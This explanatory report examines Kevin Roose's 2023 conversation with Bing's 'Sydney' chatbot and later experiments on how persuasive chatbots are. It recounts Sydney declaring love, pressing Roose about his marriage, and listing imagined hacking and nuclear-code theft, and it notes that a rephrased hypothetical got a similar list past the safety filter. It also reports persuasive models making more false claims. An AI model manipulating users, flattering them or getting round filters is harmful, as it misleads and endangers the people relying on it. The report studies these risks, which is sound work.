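# Kevin Roose's 2023 warning that chatbots' influence on users is a bigger problem than their factual errors

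## The conversation, the column and the public response

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, spent two hours chatting with a chatbot that Microsoft had built into its search engine, Bing. The chatbot gave its name as Sydney, wrote that it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife. Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for Bing's chat mode, and people came to use it for the persona that appeared in long conversations that month. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), the column he published on 16 February alongside the transcript, Roose wrote that he had thought the biggest problem with such systems was their factual errors, but now worried more about what they might lead people to do.

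### Language models and hallucination

A chatbot writes its replies using a language model, a system trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) explained this to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, using word pairs as an example. "Happy birthday" is far more common than "happy under", so a model that has counted such pairs will predict "birthday" after "happy". A model that uses only the previous word produces gibberish, while using the previous three words produces passable grammar but no overall meaning. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, used about the previous 3,000 words and could write coherent essays and computer programs.

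Developers give chatbots further training, known as post-training, because prediction alone does not make a good conversation partner. Russell described two stages of it for ChatGPT. Paid workers first wrote thousands of sample conversations in pairs, with one playing the user and the other a polite and helpful machine. Then thousands of people ranked possible answers for qualities such as accuracy and politeness, and the system learned from the rankings what a good answer looks like. Russell wrote that this made racist remarks and dangerous advice rarer but did not eliminate them.

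A model trained this way can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. When a chatbot presents a false statement as fact, people in the field call it a hallucination. Russell described a medical researcher who asked ChatGPT how common harmful reactions to opioids were. The summary looked entirely believable and cited four references. Three did not support the figures, and the fourth did not exist, although its supposed authors were real people.

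### Bing's launch and the hunt for mistakes

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023 and put everyone else on a waitlist. It ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft described as more powerful than ChatGPT and customized for search. The company promised "complete answers" instead of lists of links, and a chat mode for harder tasks such as planning a trip. Microsoft was selling a search engine, so the accuracy of its answers was the obvious thing to check.

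Chatbots' factual errors were already a major news story when Roose's column appeared on 16 February. The day before, Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, reported errors that the independent researcher Dmitri Brereton had found in Microsoft's launch demonstration of Bing. In summarizing an earnings report from the clothing company Gap, Bing had put the adjusted operating margin at 5.9% instead of 3.9%. The summary also gave Gap's sales forecast as growth in the low double digits, when the company expected sales to fall. Google had fared worse in the market after its rival chatbot, Bard, credited the James Webb Space Telescope with a first in the observation of distant planets that belonged to a telescope in Chile. Shares in Google's parent company fell 8%, a loss of around $100 billion, after Reuters reported the mistake.

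Roose had been relaxed about chatbots' factual errors. In a column a week earlier, he announced that he was replacing Google with Bing as his default search engine. Newser quoted his view that "fixating on the areas where these tools fall short" meant missing what they got right. He withdrew his endorsement of Bing in his second column because of the chatbot's potential influence on users, not the factual errors that other critics had been documenting.

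### The conversation of 14 February

The transcript begins tamely. Roose asked the chatbot who it was, and it said it was the chat mode of Bing. It declined to give its code name, and when he suggested "Sydney", which the press had already reported, it asked how he knew. It also declined to show him its rules, though it wrote that it felt good about them and trusted the people who had made them. When Roose asked what ability it would like to have, it said it would like to see images. When he asked what stressed it out, it mentioned people who try to trick or manipulate it.

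In his fifteenth message, Roose changed the subject to the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide and repress, and asked what the chatbot's was like. The chatbot summarized Jung from web results and expressed doubt that it had one. Roose asked it to tap into the feeling anyway and to be "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot first reminded him that this was an experiment and "not the real me", then said that if it had a shadow self, that self would be tired of its rules and of the Bing team, and would want to be free, powerful and alive.

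Three times after this, the chatbot began an answer that disappeared and was replaced by a stock apology. Roose thought Microsoft's safety filter had removed the answers, and the transcript contains only his bracketed descriptions of them. The first listed destructive acts, including hacking and spreading propaganda. When Roose rephrased the question as purely hypothetical, he got a similar list that stayed on the screen. Its last item was deceiving users into doing things that were "illegal, immoral, or dangerous". He then asked for the shadow self's ultimate fantasy. The answer described a deadly virus, people arguing until they killed each other, and the theft of nuclear codes before it too disappeared.

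The chatbot then asked to change the subject. Roose pressed on, "as a friend", and it called him pushy and manipulative and told him to go away. He apologized, and the two agreed to be friends. In a less remembered part of the conversation, the chatbot produced an ordinary hallucination, naming three of its makers and giving them surnames, hobbies and funny stories. When Roose said he could not find them on the companies' websites, it replied that these were not their real names.

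The third deleted answer came when Roose asked how the chatbot would hack into any system on the internet, as it had just boasted it could. By his description, it began to explain how it would persuade bank employees to give up customer information, and persuade staff at nuclear plants to hand over access codes. Of everything in the transcript this passage lies closest to the warning that Roose went on to give, because the imagined weapon was talk. (In the column he merges it with the answer about the virus, but the two were some way apart.)

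About an hour into the conversation, Roose wrote that he trusted and liked the chatbot. It said the same of him and offered to tell him a secret. It then said that it was really Sydney, "a chat mode of OpenAI Codex", and that it was in love with him. The name was genuine, but the rest of the self-description was wrong. Codex was OpenAI's system for writing computer code, while Bing ran on an early version of a different model, GPT-4.

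For most of the second hour, the chatbot kept returning to love, even when Roose asked about films or programming languages. When he suggested it might be "love-bombing" him, or showing affection to manipulate him, it denied having any motive except love. He wrote that he was married, and it answered that he was not happy and that his spouse did not know him. When he mentioned the lovely Valentine's Day dinner the couple had just had, the chatbot called the dinner boring and said he was in love with Sydney. In his column, Roose describes all this as an attempt to convince him to leave his wife. The chatbot never explicitly told him to leave her, but it said in several messages that he wanted and needed to be with Sydney, so his summary is fair.

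Near the end, Roose asked the chatbot for help buying a rake, to see whether it could still act like a search engine. It replied with sensible paragraphs on materials, handles and types of garden debris. Roose thanked it and said he had the feeling it wanted to talk about something else. In its last message, the chatbot said it just wanted "to love you and be loved by you", then asked whether he believed, trusted and liked it, as it had at the end of most of its messages for an hour.

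### The warning and its caveats

Roose wrote in the column that he no longer believed the biggest problem with AI models was their "propensity for factual errors". He worried instead that the technology "will learn how to influence human users", sometimes talking them into destructive or harmful acts, and that it might "perhaps eventually grow capable of carrying out its own dangerous acts".

Roose was definite that he no longer considered factual errors the biggest problem, but he described influence and dangerous action as things he feared might happen in the future, and he used "perhaps" only for the second. He did not claim that Sydney had influenced him in the way he described, beyond leaving him unsettled and short of sleep. He also noted that Bing could only write about the destructive acts it listed, not carry them out.

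Roose attached several caveats. He acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone", which critics have since raised as an objection. He expected most people to use Bing for homework and shopping, not for two hours of existential questions. He also acknowledged that Microsoft and OpenAI had limited the release because they knew people might misuse the technology, and that they would go on adjusting what the chatbot could say. Sydney was not sentient, he wrote, and models of this kind were only guessing which answer best suited the context. He suggested that it might have drawn on science fiction in which a machine seduces a human, or that his own questions might have set the tone, but he doubted that anyone would ever know exactly why it responded as it did.

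Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, did not know why the chatbot had replied as it did either. Roose interviewed him on 15 February, the day after the conversation, and Scott called the exchange "part of the learning process" and something no laboratory test would have turned up. He said most chats were shorter and more focused, and the length and range of this one might have contributed to the odd replies. In general, he said, the further a user teases a model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. Mollman (2023), in the *Fortune* article *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*, repeated these remarks from Roose's interview, so the column is their only original source.

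Scott's wording implied that Sydney's declarations were hallucinations, another kind of false output that better accuracy might fix. Roose was trying to shift attention away from such errors. He partly agreed with Scott, writing that the models "hallucinate, and make up emotions where none really exist", but he was alarmed by the effect that such output could have on the person reading it.

### Microsoft's limits and the users' reaction

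Before the column appeared, Microsoft acknowledged in a 15 February post, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, that Bing could become repetitive or give replies outside its "designed tone" in sessions of 15 or more questions. It attributed this to very long sessions, which could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and to the model sometimes mirroring the user's tone. Microsoft said most people would not run into this because it took a lot of prompting. The company was also working on the factual errors, and promised in the same post to quadruple the source data that the model received for questions about things like financial reports.

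Microsoft introduced the limits on 17 February in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. It capped conversations at five turns (each one question and one reply) per session and 50 per day, and Bing cleared its memory of the conversation after each session. Its explanation was again that long sessions confuse the model, and it added that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. In Roose's transcript, his fifth message was the request to see the rules, so under the new limit he would never have reached the shadow self or the declaration of love, which came more than forty messages in.

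Bing also began to refuse certain topics. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings* reported that the chatbot ended the conversation when a user mentioned "feelings" or "Sydney".

It is hard to say how much of this Roose caused. A year later he wrote that Microsoft had given Bing a "lobotomy" after his column ran. The order of events is right, but neither of Microsoft's posts names him, and several other testers had made similar complaints, though his was probably the most prominent. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), a report by the broadcaster NPR, described how the chatbot had complained to the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien about news coverage of its false statements, then insulted him and compared him to Hitler. Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the launch, told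 NPR that there were "literally a handful" of such cases among the million people then testing the chatbot. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told NPR that this was not a responsible way to release a product to so many people.

Many users hated the limits. Futurism collected complaints that answers had become too short and that Bing was now "pretty much useless" for programming. One user argued that the cap made the chatbot's inaccuracy worse, because a session could end before you had corrected a statement you knew to be false. A measure against strange behavior could thus make the chatbot less factually reliable, at least for people willing to dispute its answers.

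Microsoft relented within days. It promised to bring back longer chats and first raised the caps to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to a company post quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Digital Trends (2023) reported a daily limit of 100 turns from 24 February, then limits of ten per session and 120 per day on 8 March. By 25 March, the limits were 20 per session and 200 per day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). Five weeks after the clampdown, users again had enough turns to ask the question about the shadow self, but not to chat for as long as Roose had.

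### From a product complaint to a policy argument

Others drew larger conclusions from Sydney. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* mentioned Roose only in passing and focused on Marvin von Hagen, a German student who had published Bing's hidden rules and whom the chatbot later described as a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Its main expert was Connor Leahy, chief executive of the London AI safety company Conjecture, who said that Bing "is the type of system that I expect will become existentially dangerous". This widely circulated quotation was a prediction about what systems like Bing would become, and according to the article, Leahy saw no immediate danger of that kind. He was more direct about influence, saying in the present tense that such a system "can convince people to do things, it can threaten people", though he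 gave no example of someone Bing had convinced.

Russell used Roose's conversation with Sydney to support his argument in written testimony for a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 25 July 2023 (U.S. Senate, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). His spoken opening statement, reproduced in full in *AI Regulation* (Russell, 2023), does not refer to Roose. It lists manipulation among the risks that people already recognize, then turns to the control of machines more capable than humans.

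Russell argued that a language model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up the writers' goals, such as winning an argument, selling a product or getting someone to marry them. In his account, a conversation can switch on one of these goals as a "mode", and the model will then tend to choose words that serve it. He found this "quite apparent" in Roose's transcript, where something seemed to have activated a "marry me" goal. He also thought that if hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every day, and the chatbots have absorbed goals of persuasion, they could shift public opinion on a large scale without anyone intending it. His example was a slow rise in hostility towards China that made nuclear war more likely.

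This supplies a mechanism, missing from the column, by which a text predictor might come to influence people, but it remains a conjecture. Russell wrote that models may form objectives of their own and that nobody could find out what those were, and a single transcript cannot settle the matter. He did not adopt Roose's ranking, either. His testimony treats hallucination as a separate danger, and most of the harm that could be documented in mid-2023 came from such errors: a court had fined two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented, and real people had been falsely accused of crimes. His evidence of influence was Roose's transcript and users who had grown attached to companion chatbots.

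### What Roose has said since

In February 2024, Roose called the Sydney column probably the most consequential thing he would ever write, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*. He cited the news coverage, mentions in congressional hearings and the change in how companies built their products. He had heard that engineers at one firm listed not breaking up his marriage as the top priority for a release. By then, he wrote, chatbots were not "going rogue and seducing users en masse", and his main complaint was that they had become dull. He thought Microsoft had been right to pull Sydney back, but he regretted that the backlash had pushed companies towards bland office assistants.

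That is a partial retreat from the alarm of the year before, but not quite from the warning, which was about what the technology would later learn to do. He briefly mentioned that smaller companies such as Replika and Character.AI had built successful businesses on chatbots with strong personalities. At the time, families had not yet begun to sue chatbot makers over users' deaths.

Roose next experimented with gentler forms of influence. He spent a month with AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, and found them "surprisingly good company", according to the summary on his website. Later in 2024, he found that several chatbots described him in hostile terms, which he attributed to the many writings about Sydney in their training data. He tried to change what they said, describing this as manipulating them, and reported that it "sort of" worked.

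Roose left the *Times* in 2026 and now writes for *The Atlantic*. His book *The AGI Chronicles*, published in October 2026, draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It covers the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people in every area. KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026) introduced AGI as both the field's holy grail and the source of its biggest fears. This subject is closer to his worry about machines acting dangerously than to his worry about machines persuading people. On his website he describes the Sydney conversation as one that started a global debate about AI safety, and he does not mention influence or errors. He does not return to the comparison between influence and errors in the 2024 column or in his summaries of the later work, so his statement of it remains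 the two sentences from February 2023.

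## What the warning claims, and whether the conversation supports it

Roose ranked influence above factual error without defining either. Sydney's claim that he was not happily married seems to be both a factual error and an attempt to influence him, so the ranking means little until it is clear what counts as each.

### Influence, persuasion, manipulation and error

Influence is any change a chatbot causes in what a user believes, feels or does. Persuasion is influence through an attempt to change someone's mind, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. A factual error is a hallucination, whether or not anyone believes it.

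Jones and Bergen (2024) use much the same terms in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, their review of research on persuasive language models. They warn that there may be no sharp line between honest persuasion and manipulation, because a persuader can mislead just by choosing which true facts to mention.

Although the word "attempt" suggests intent, this report uses it for any message that presses a user towards a conclusion, whether or not the system behind the message has intentions. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) likewise leaves intent out of its definition of AI persuasion, because a system may change users' beliefs in ways its designers never planned.

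Suppose a chatbot gives a cyclist sound reasons to wear a helmet, and she starts wearing one. It has influenced her by persuasion, without manipulation or error. Nobody would object to this, so Roose's worry cannot be about influence in itself. Now suppose the chatbot tells a man that his dull novel is brilliant, and he keeps chatting because he likes hearing it. That is manipulation because it appeals to his vanity, even though a fact-checker might find nothing to correct.

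A chatbot that gets the year of a film wrong has made a factual error, usually a harmless one. If the user believes it, the chatbot has also influenced the user. Jones and Bergen call this non-strategic deception, meaning that the user ends up with a false belief although no reward or instruction led the model to mislead. In one well-known exchange, Bing also pressed a user to give up a true belief. The podcast host Derek Thompson recounted in The Ringer (2023) that the user had asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing. Bing insisted that the year was 2022, and when the user corrected it, it demanded that he admit he was wrong and apologize.

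"You're not happily married" was both a factual error and attempted manipulation. Roose had just told the chatbot the opposite, and it had no other information about his marriage. The sentence was also part of a long run of messages pressing him to return the chatbot's love. It influenced him by leaving him "thoroughly creeped out", but it did not persuade him.

Most errors do their harm through someone's beliefs, so on the broadest definition of influence, most harm from error is also harm from influence, and Roose's ranking is automatically right. It is more useful to sort cases by what would have prevented the harm. The harm belongs to error if replacing the wrong fact with the right one would have been enough, and to influence if the chatbot could have done the same damage with every fact right. Some cases will need both labels, such as when a chatbot uses a false claim to talk someone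 into a dangerous act.

### The argument and its earlier versions

Roose's conclusion needs four premises:

1. Chatbots can influence people.
2. They will get better at it.
3. Some of that influence will cause serious harm.
4. That harm will exceed the harm from factual errors.

(His further worry, that AI might carry out dangerous acts of its own, is a separate claim, and the argument works without it.)

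The column does support the claim that chatbots can influence people, since a seasoned technology reporter lost sleep after a conversation with one. Its best evidence is the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Roose mentions Lemoine for another purpose, recalling that he rolled his eyes at the engineer's "credulity." Burtell and Woodside treat the episode as unplanned persuasion. Google did not want LaMDA to convince anyone that it was sentient, but the chatbot convinced Lemoine, who went public and lost his job.

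Roose only asserts that chatbots will get better at influencing users. In the Ringer interview a few days later, he placed Bing in a series of improving models from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4, which OpenAI had yet to release. That progress is a good reason to expect more fluent chatbots, but they will be more persuasive only if fluency is what persuades people. His only evidence of serious harm is Sydney's list of imagined misdeeds. He does not argue that this harm will exceed the harm from errors, or estimate how much harm errors do.

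Others had already made a fuller case that AI would become persuasive and that this could be dangerous. In a 2021 essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued that developers could train a model to persuade fairly easily, because feedback is quick and cheap. They could pay people to chat with it and then ask them their opinions. At $20 an hour, she calculated, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats. She also thought persuaders are limited mainly by how much time they can spend with each person. Canvassers hardly change anyone's politics, but friends and partners probably have much more effect, and an AI companion could talk to someone for as long as they liked.

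Barnes also took the doubts seriously. She thought that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate and that most past alarms about declining public reasoning had been wrong. She considered an AI that half of people would come to trust above other sources, even after being told it might lie to them. She gave a 15% chance that this would become possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, and a 30% chance for a companion with the sway of a charismatic partner. She called these numbers "very made-up" and judged the whole threat to be perhaps ten times smaller than that of powerful AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

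Burtell and Woodside, whose paper came out soon after Roose's column, listed reasons why AI might persuade better than people do. It can draft many replies and pick the most persuasive, it never tires, and it has no reputation to protect. But a chatbot has no body language or firsthand experience, such as having eaten at a restaurant it recommends, and people may distrust it because it is a machine. Roose ranked influence as a bigger problem than factual errors, but neither his column nor the paper compares the harm from the two. Burtell and Woodside don't make that ranking, and they discuss hallucination as one more way chatbots can mislead people.

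### How a chatbot could learn to influence people

Roose wrote that the technology "will learn" to influence users, which could happen in several ways. The most obvious is that someone trains or instructs a chatbot to persuade. Ezra Klein, Roose's colleague at the *Times*, feared this more than he feared Sydney. In a column of 26 February 2023, reprinted by Portside as *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?*, he described a Bing with access to his personal data, coolly manipulating him for whichever advertiser had paid the most.

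The instruction need not be detailed. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, cite studies in which models told only to be persuasive used flattery, emotional appeals and false authority. The commercial motive is also stronger than it was in 2023. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would soon test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) presents such moves as early signs of companies profiting from manipulating their users. An advertisement beside an answer is much milder than an answer written to sell, but it gives the company a reason to blur the distinction.

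A company can also produce a manipulative chatbot unintentionally. The people who rank answers in post-training often prefer those that agree with them, and a model trained on their rankings can become sycophantic, tending to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. Barnes predicted in 2021 that training on "naive customer feedback" would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear.

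Rewarding a chatbot for holding users' attention carries a similar risk. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot from Microsoft's Asian arm, which its developers optimized for the number of turns in a conversation. It averaged 23 turns per session, compared with nine when people text each other. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, a model used for advertising and rewarded for sales could find ways to exploit people that no engineer designed.

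Finally, a system might influence people in pursuit of its own aims. Barnes pointed out that an AI capable of superhuman planning might manipulate people as one way to gain power. This version of the warning is the closest to science fiction, and Roose's conversation offers the least support for it.

Sydney does not fit any of these descriptions well. It flattered Roose, but a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed that he was happily married. Nobody has reported that Microsoft told it to seduce users, though its hidden instructions did call for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging". *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) reproduces those instructions as the chatbot disclosed them. Jones and Bergen mention the plainer possibility that a model may produce persuasive text simply because its training data contained examples. If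 so, Sydney was imitating seduction without having learned whether it worked, which might explain why it did it so badly.

### Objections from February and March 2023

Critics immediately said that Roose had steered the chatbot. Klein wrote that Roose "wanted Sydney to get weird" and that the system had given him the kind of story people often write about AI. McGregor went through the transcript in a piece for the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near-harms from AI. He compared the chatbot to an improv comedian, who accepts whatever a partner says and builds on it. In his view, Roose's messages were "programming Sydney's identity".

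They have a point, especially about the declaration of love, which was fairly predictable given the conversation before it. Roose writes in the column that it came "out of nowhere", and repeats the phrase in his introduction to the transcript. But he had earlier praised the chatbot for being "honest and vulnerable", told it that vulnerability was often the key to forming relationships, and asked whether they could be friends. Shortly before the declaration, it asked whether he trusted and liked it, and he replied "i trust you and i like you!" It then offered to tell him a secret, and he asked for "something you've never told anyone".

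Still, the chatbot did some of the steering. It was the first to bring up trust, liking and secrets, and Roose never wrote anything romantic. Klein's explanation fails for the second hour, when the chatbot kept returning to love although Roose was asking for something else. McGregor's explanation, that more of the same is the most likely continuation once a conversation has gone so far in this direction, fits better. Roose told The Ringer that he had been "testing the boundaries", but a lonely user might write the same messages sincerely. The objection that Roose steered the conversation therefore undermines the idea that he had uncovered a hidden personality, but it does much less to weaken the worry about what such a chatbot could do to someone.

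A stronger objection to the warning is that Sydney did not persuade Roose of anything. He called its personality "very persuasive and borderline manipulative", in a remark that Klein quotes, but he told the chatbot that he was not in love with it and suspected it of love-bombing. A philosophy professor writing in Fortune (2023) found it easy to imagine other users asking Sydney for guidance on important decisions, or becoming attached to it. That is plausible, since a reporter who tests chatbots for a living is hard to persuade, but it is not evidence that this happened to anyone. Lemoine's case is a better reply to the objection, because he too knew how these systems worked and a chatbot still changed his mind.

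One conversation also shows little about ordinary use, but Roose's was not unique. Mollman (2023) reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Sydney had rattled users months before the new Bing's launch. Ben Thompson, whose Stratechery newsletter Roose quotes in the column, also spent about two hours with Sydney. He had already concluded that "the entire focus on facts" was "missing the point", though he drew a happier lesson and wanted Microsoft to release Sydney without its restraints.

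Thompson's account also supports the critics' case. Copying other people's prompts never seemed to work for him, and he compared finding Sydney to a video game where the player keeps starting again. The chatbot was likely to turn back into plain Bing whenever it ran a web search. If so, people who used Bing as a search engine were unlikely to meet Sydney by accident. The other reports show that the behavior recurred, but not how often.

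Other critics objected to any talk of what a chatbot wants. In *People keep anthropomorphizing AI. Here’s why*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) blamed clickbait headlines and Microsoft's design for encouraging people to treat a text predictor as a person. James Vincent of *The Verge*, quoted in Roblog's *Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing* (2023), called chatbots a mirror. He argued that they learn from human stories and reflect them back, and that people think they have "spotted another form of life".

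Roose invited this criticism by writing of Sydney's "dark fantasies", even though he denied that it was sentient. But a chatbot doesn't need a mind to influence its users. The law professor Michael Dorf made this point using the example of viruses, which are certainly not sentient but can still cause terrible suffering (Dorf, in *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Hal*). Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted that people who see a chatbot as a person might be more inclined to act on its harmful suggestions, so the mistake they were criticizing is one way a chatbot gains influence.

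The objection does change who is to blame. On the day the column appeared, Willison (2023) quoted the journalist Benj Edwards, who called it "deeply manipulative" to give people the impression that Bing had feelings. Edwards was accusing a company, and McGregor likewise urged people to treat a chatbot's output as intended by whoever is responsible for moderating it.

### What would make one problem bigger

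Whether influence is a bigger problem than error depends on how often each causes harm, how severe the harm is, how easily the user notices, and whether anyone can undo it. In 2023 errors were common. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell told Klein that language models are "essentially trained to make up things that look like facts". Users can check a factual claim against another source, as Roose did when he looked on the companies' websites for the makers Sydney had invented. Manipulation is often harder to spot because, as Smith and colleagues observe, it can feel like personalized or helpful advice.

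Neither factual errors nor influence on users is consistently harder to reverse. Correcting a date is easier than repairing a marriage, but a wrong drug dose can kill, and the effect of a compliment may fade within hours.

Which problem is bigger can depend on how severe each harm is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in every million conversations factual errors harm 1,000 people and influence harms five. If an error does one unit of harm to each person and influence does 100, errors total 1,000 units and influence totals 500, so errors are the bigger problem. If influence does 1,000 units of harm to each person instead, its total is 5,000 and it becomes the bigger problem. The totals are equal when influence does 200 units of harm to each person, or 100 if users catch half of the harmful errors in time.

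Harms have no common unit, and people will disagree about how many wasted afternoons or bad investments are as serious as one death. Roose gave no figures. His ranking makes most sense as a bet that talking a few people into something terrible would do more harm than giving a very large number of wrong answers.

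## Experiments on how far chatbots change minds and behaviour

Researchers can have people talk with a chatbot about a policy, an investment or a charity and measure how their views or behaviour change, but they cannot ethically test whether a chatbot could talk someone into something terrible. Such experiments test the first two premises of Roose's argument, that chatbots can influence people and that they will get better at it. They also suggest that the most persuasive chatbots tend to make more false claims, a link between influence and error that Roose did not mention.

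### Measuring a change of mind

The largest of these studies is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in the UK. They report 76,977 participants across three experiments, but this includes only 42,357 individuals because many took part more than once.

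Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for two to ten turns with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. A control group gave the same ratings without a persuasive conversation in between. The effect is the gap between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp). An effect of 10 pp could mean that everyone moved ten points along the scale and most stayed on the side where they started, so it doesn't show that one person in ten changed sides.

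On average, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points. It was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Earlier that year, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* experiments were much larger, so they were better able to detect a difference of about 3 percentage points.

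*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper in *Nature*, reported that chatbots could persuade voters outside Britain too, in the US, Canada and Poland. It also found large effects on Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure to legalize psychedelics.

Still, these conversations were unusual. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain objected that the British participants were paid and had given informed consent after a briefing, which no real campaign would offer.

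### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In 2023 Roose expected chatbots to grow more capable with each new model. Larger models are more persuasive, but only slightly. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in the *Science* paper that using ten times as much computing power in training would increase persuasion by about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of GPT-4o, the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points.

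The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. Burtell and Woodside had anticipated this method.

This method added an average of 2.3 percentage points to the effect of the open models, which anyone can download and modify. According to the 2025 preprint of the same study, it raised a small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, matching a much larger commercial model. That gain of about half is consistent with the published figure of up to 51% for post-training. The method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of the big commercial models.

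Training a model to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not reliably make it more persuasive, and imitation may be all that Sydney was doing. Selecting replies by their predicted effect on people did increase persuasiveness, and a company could use the same method to increase sales or time spent chatting.

The chatbots' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. The researchers compared eight strategies, and telling the chatbot to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion, appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the bare instruction.

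Personalization increased persuasion by just 0.4 percentage points. This only partly addresses Ezra Klein's fear of a Bing that knows all about its user, because the models had at most a participant's opinion, their reasons for it, and some demographic and political details.

### Chatbots against professional persuaders

The models in the *Science* study date from May 2025 or earlier. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against human experts. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 pp, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 pp more than they did. It also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 pp.

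The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters improved slightly, to 9.7 percentage points, but the gain could have been due to chance, and the AI remained 4.1 points ahead.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI without these limits produced 294 words almost instantly. With the limits, the AI's factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

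The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. The persuasive chatbot in these experiments resembles a well-briefed debater more than Sydney. That may be partly because the researchers asked for opinions on policy, where facts are relevant, while winning someone's affection might take other skills.

### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

In the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each extra checkable claim a chatbot made was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion across the different strategies. The researchers used one model to pick out 466,769 such claims and another, with web search, to rate their accuracy. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

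When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also more persuasive and less accurate than its predecessor.

To estimate what a determined persuader could achieve, the researchers used a statistical model to choose the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 percentage points, 69% more than the average of 9.4. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, or about 6.8 false claims per conversation. That is more than seven times as many as in the average conversation, which had 5.6 claims with 16.0% inaccurate, or about 0.9 false ones. The preprint gives slightly different figures for the 500 conversations, 22.1 claims and 29.7% inaccurate, which would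 make 6.6 false ones. The exact size of the top effect is less certain than the average because it comes from only 500 of the study's 91,000 conversations.

The evidence mostly suggests that false claims did not make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it persuaded no better than before, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. There is stronger evidence from all the conditions together, where false claims did not predict more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims overall.

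Listeners did not penalize inaccuracy either. In the contest with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). Training that rewards only persuasion will therefore do little to discourage errors.

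In all three countries of the *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing candidates.

### Persuading people of things that are false

A chatbot can argue either side of most policy questions honestly, but conspiracy theories are a harder test because their conclusions are usually false. In 2024 Thomas Costello and two colleagues reported in *Science* that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in such theories, which made persuasive chatbots look like a way to counter misinformation.

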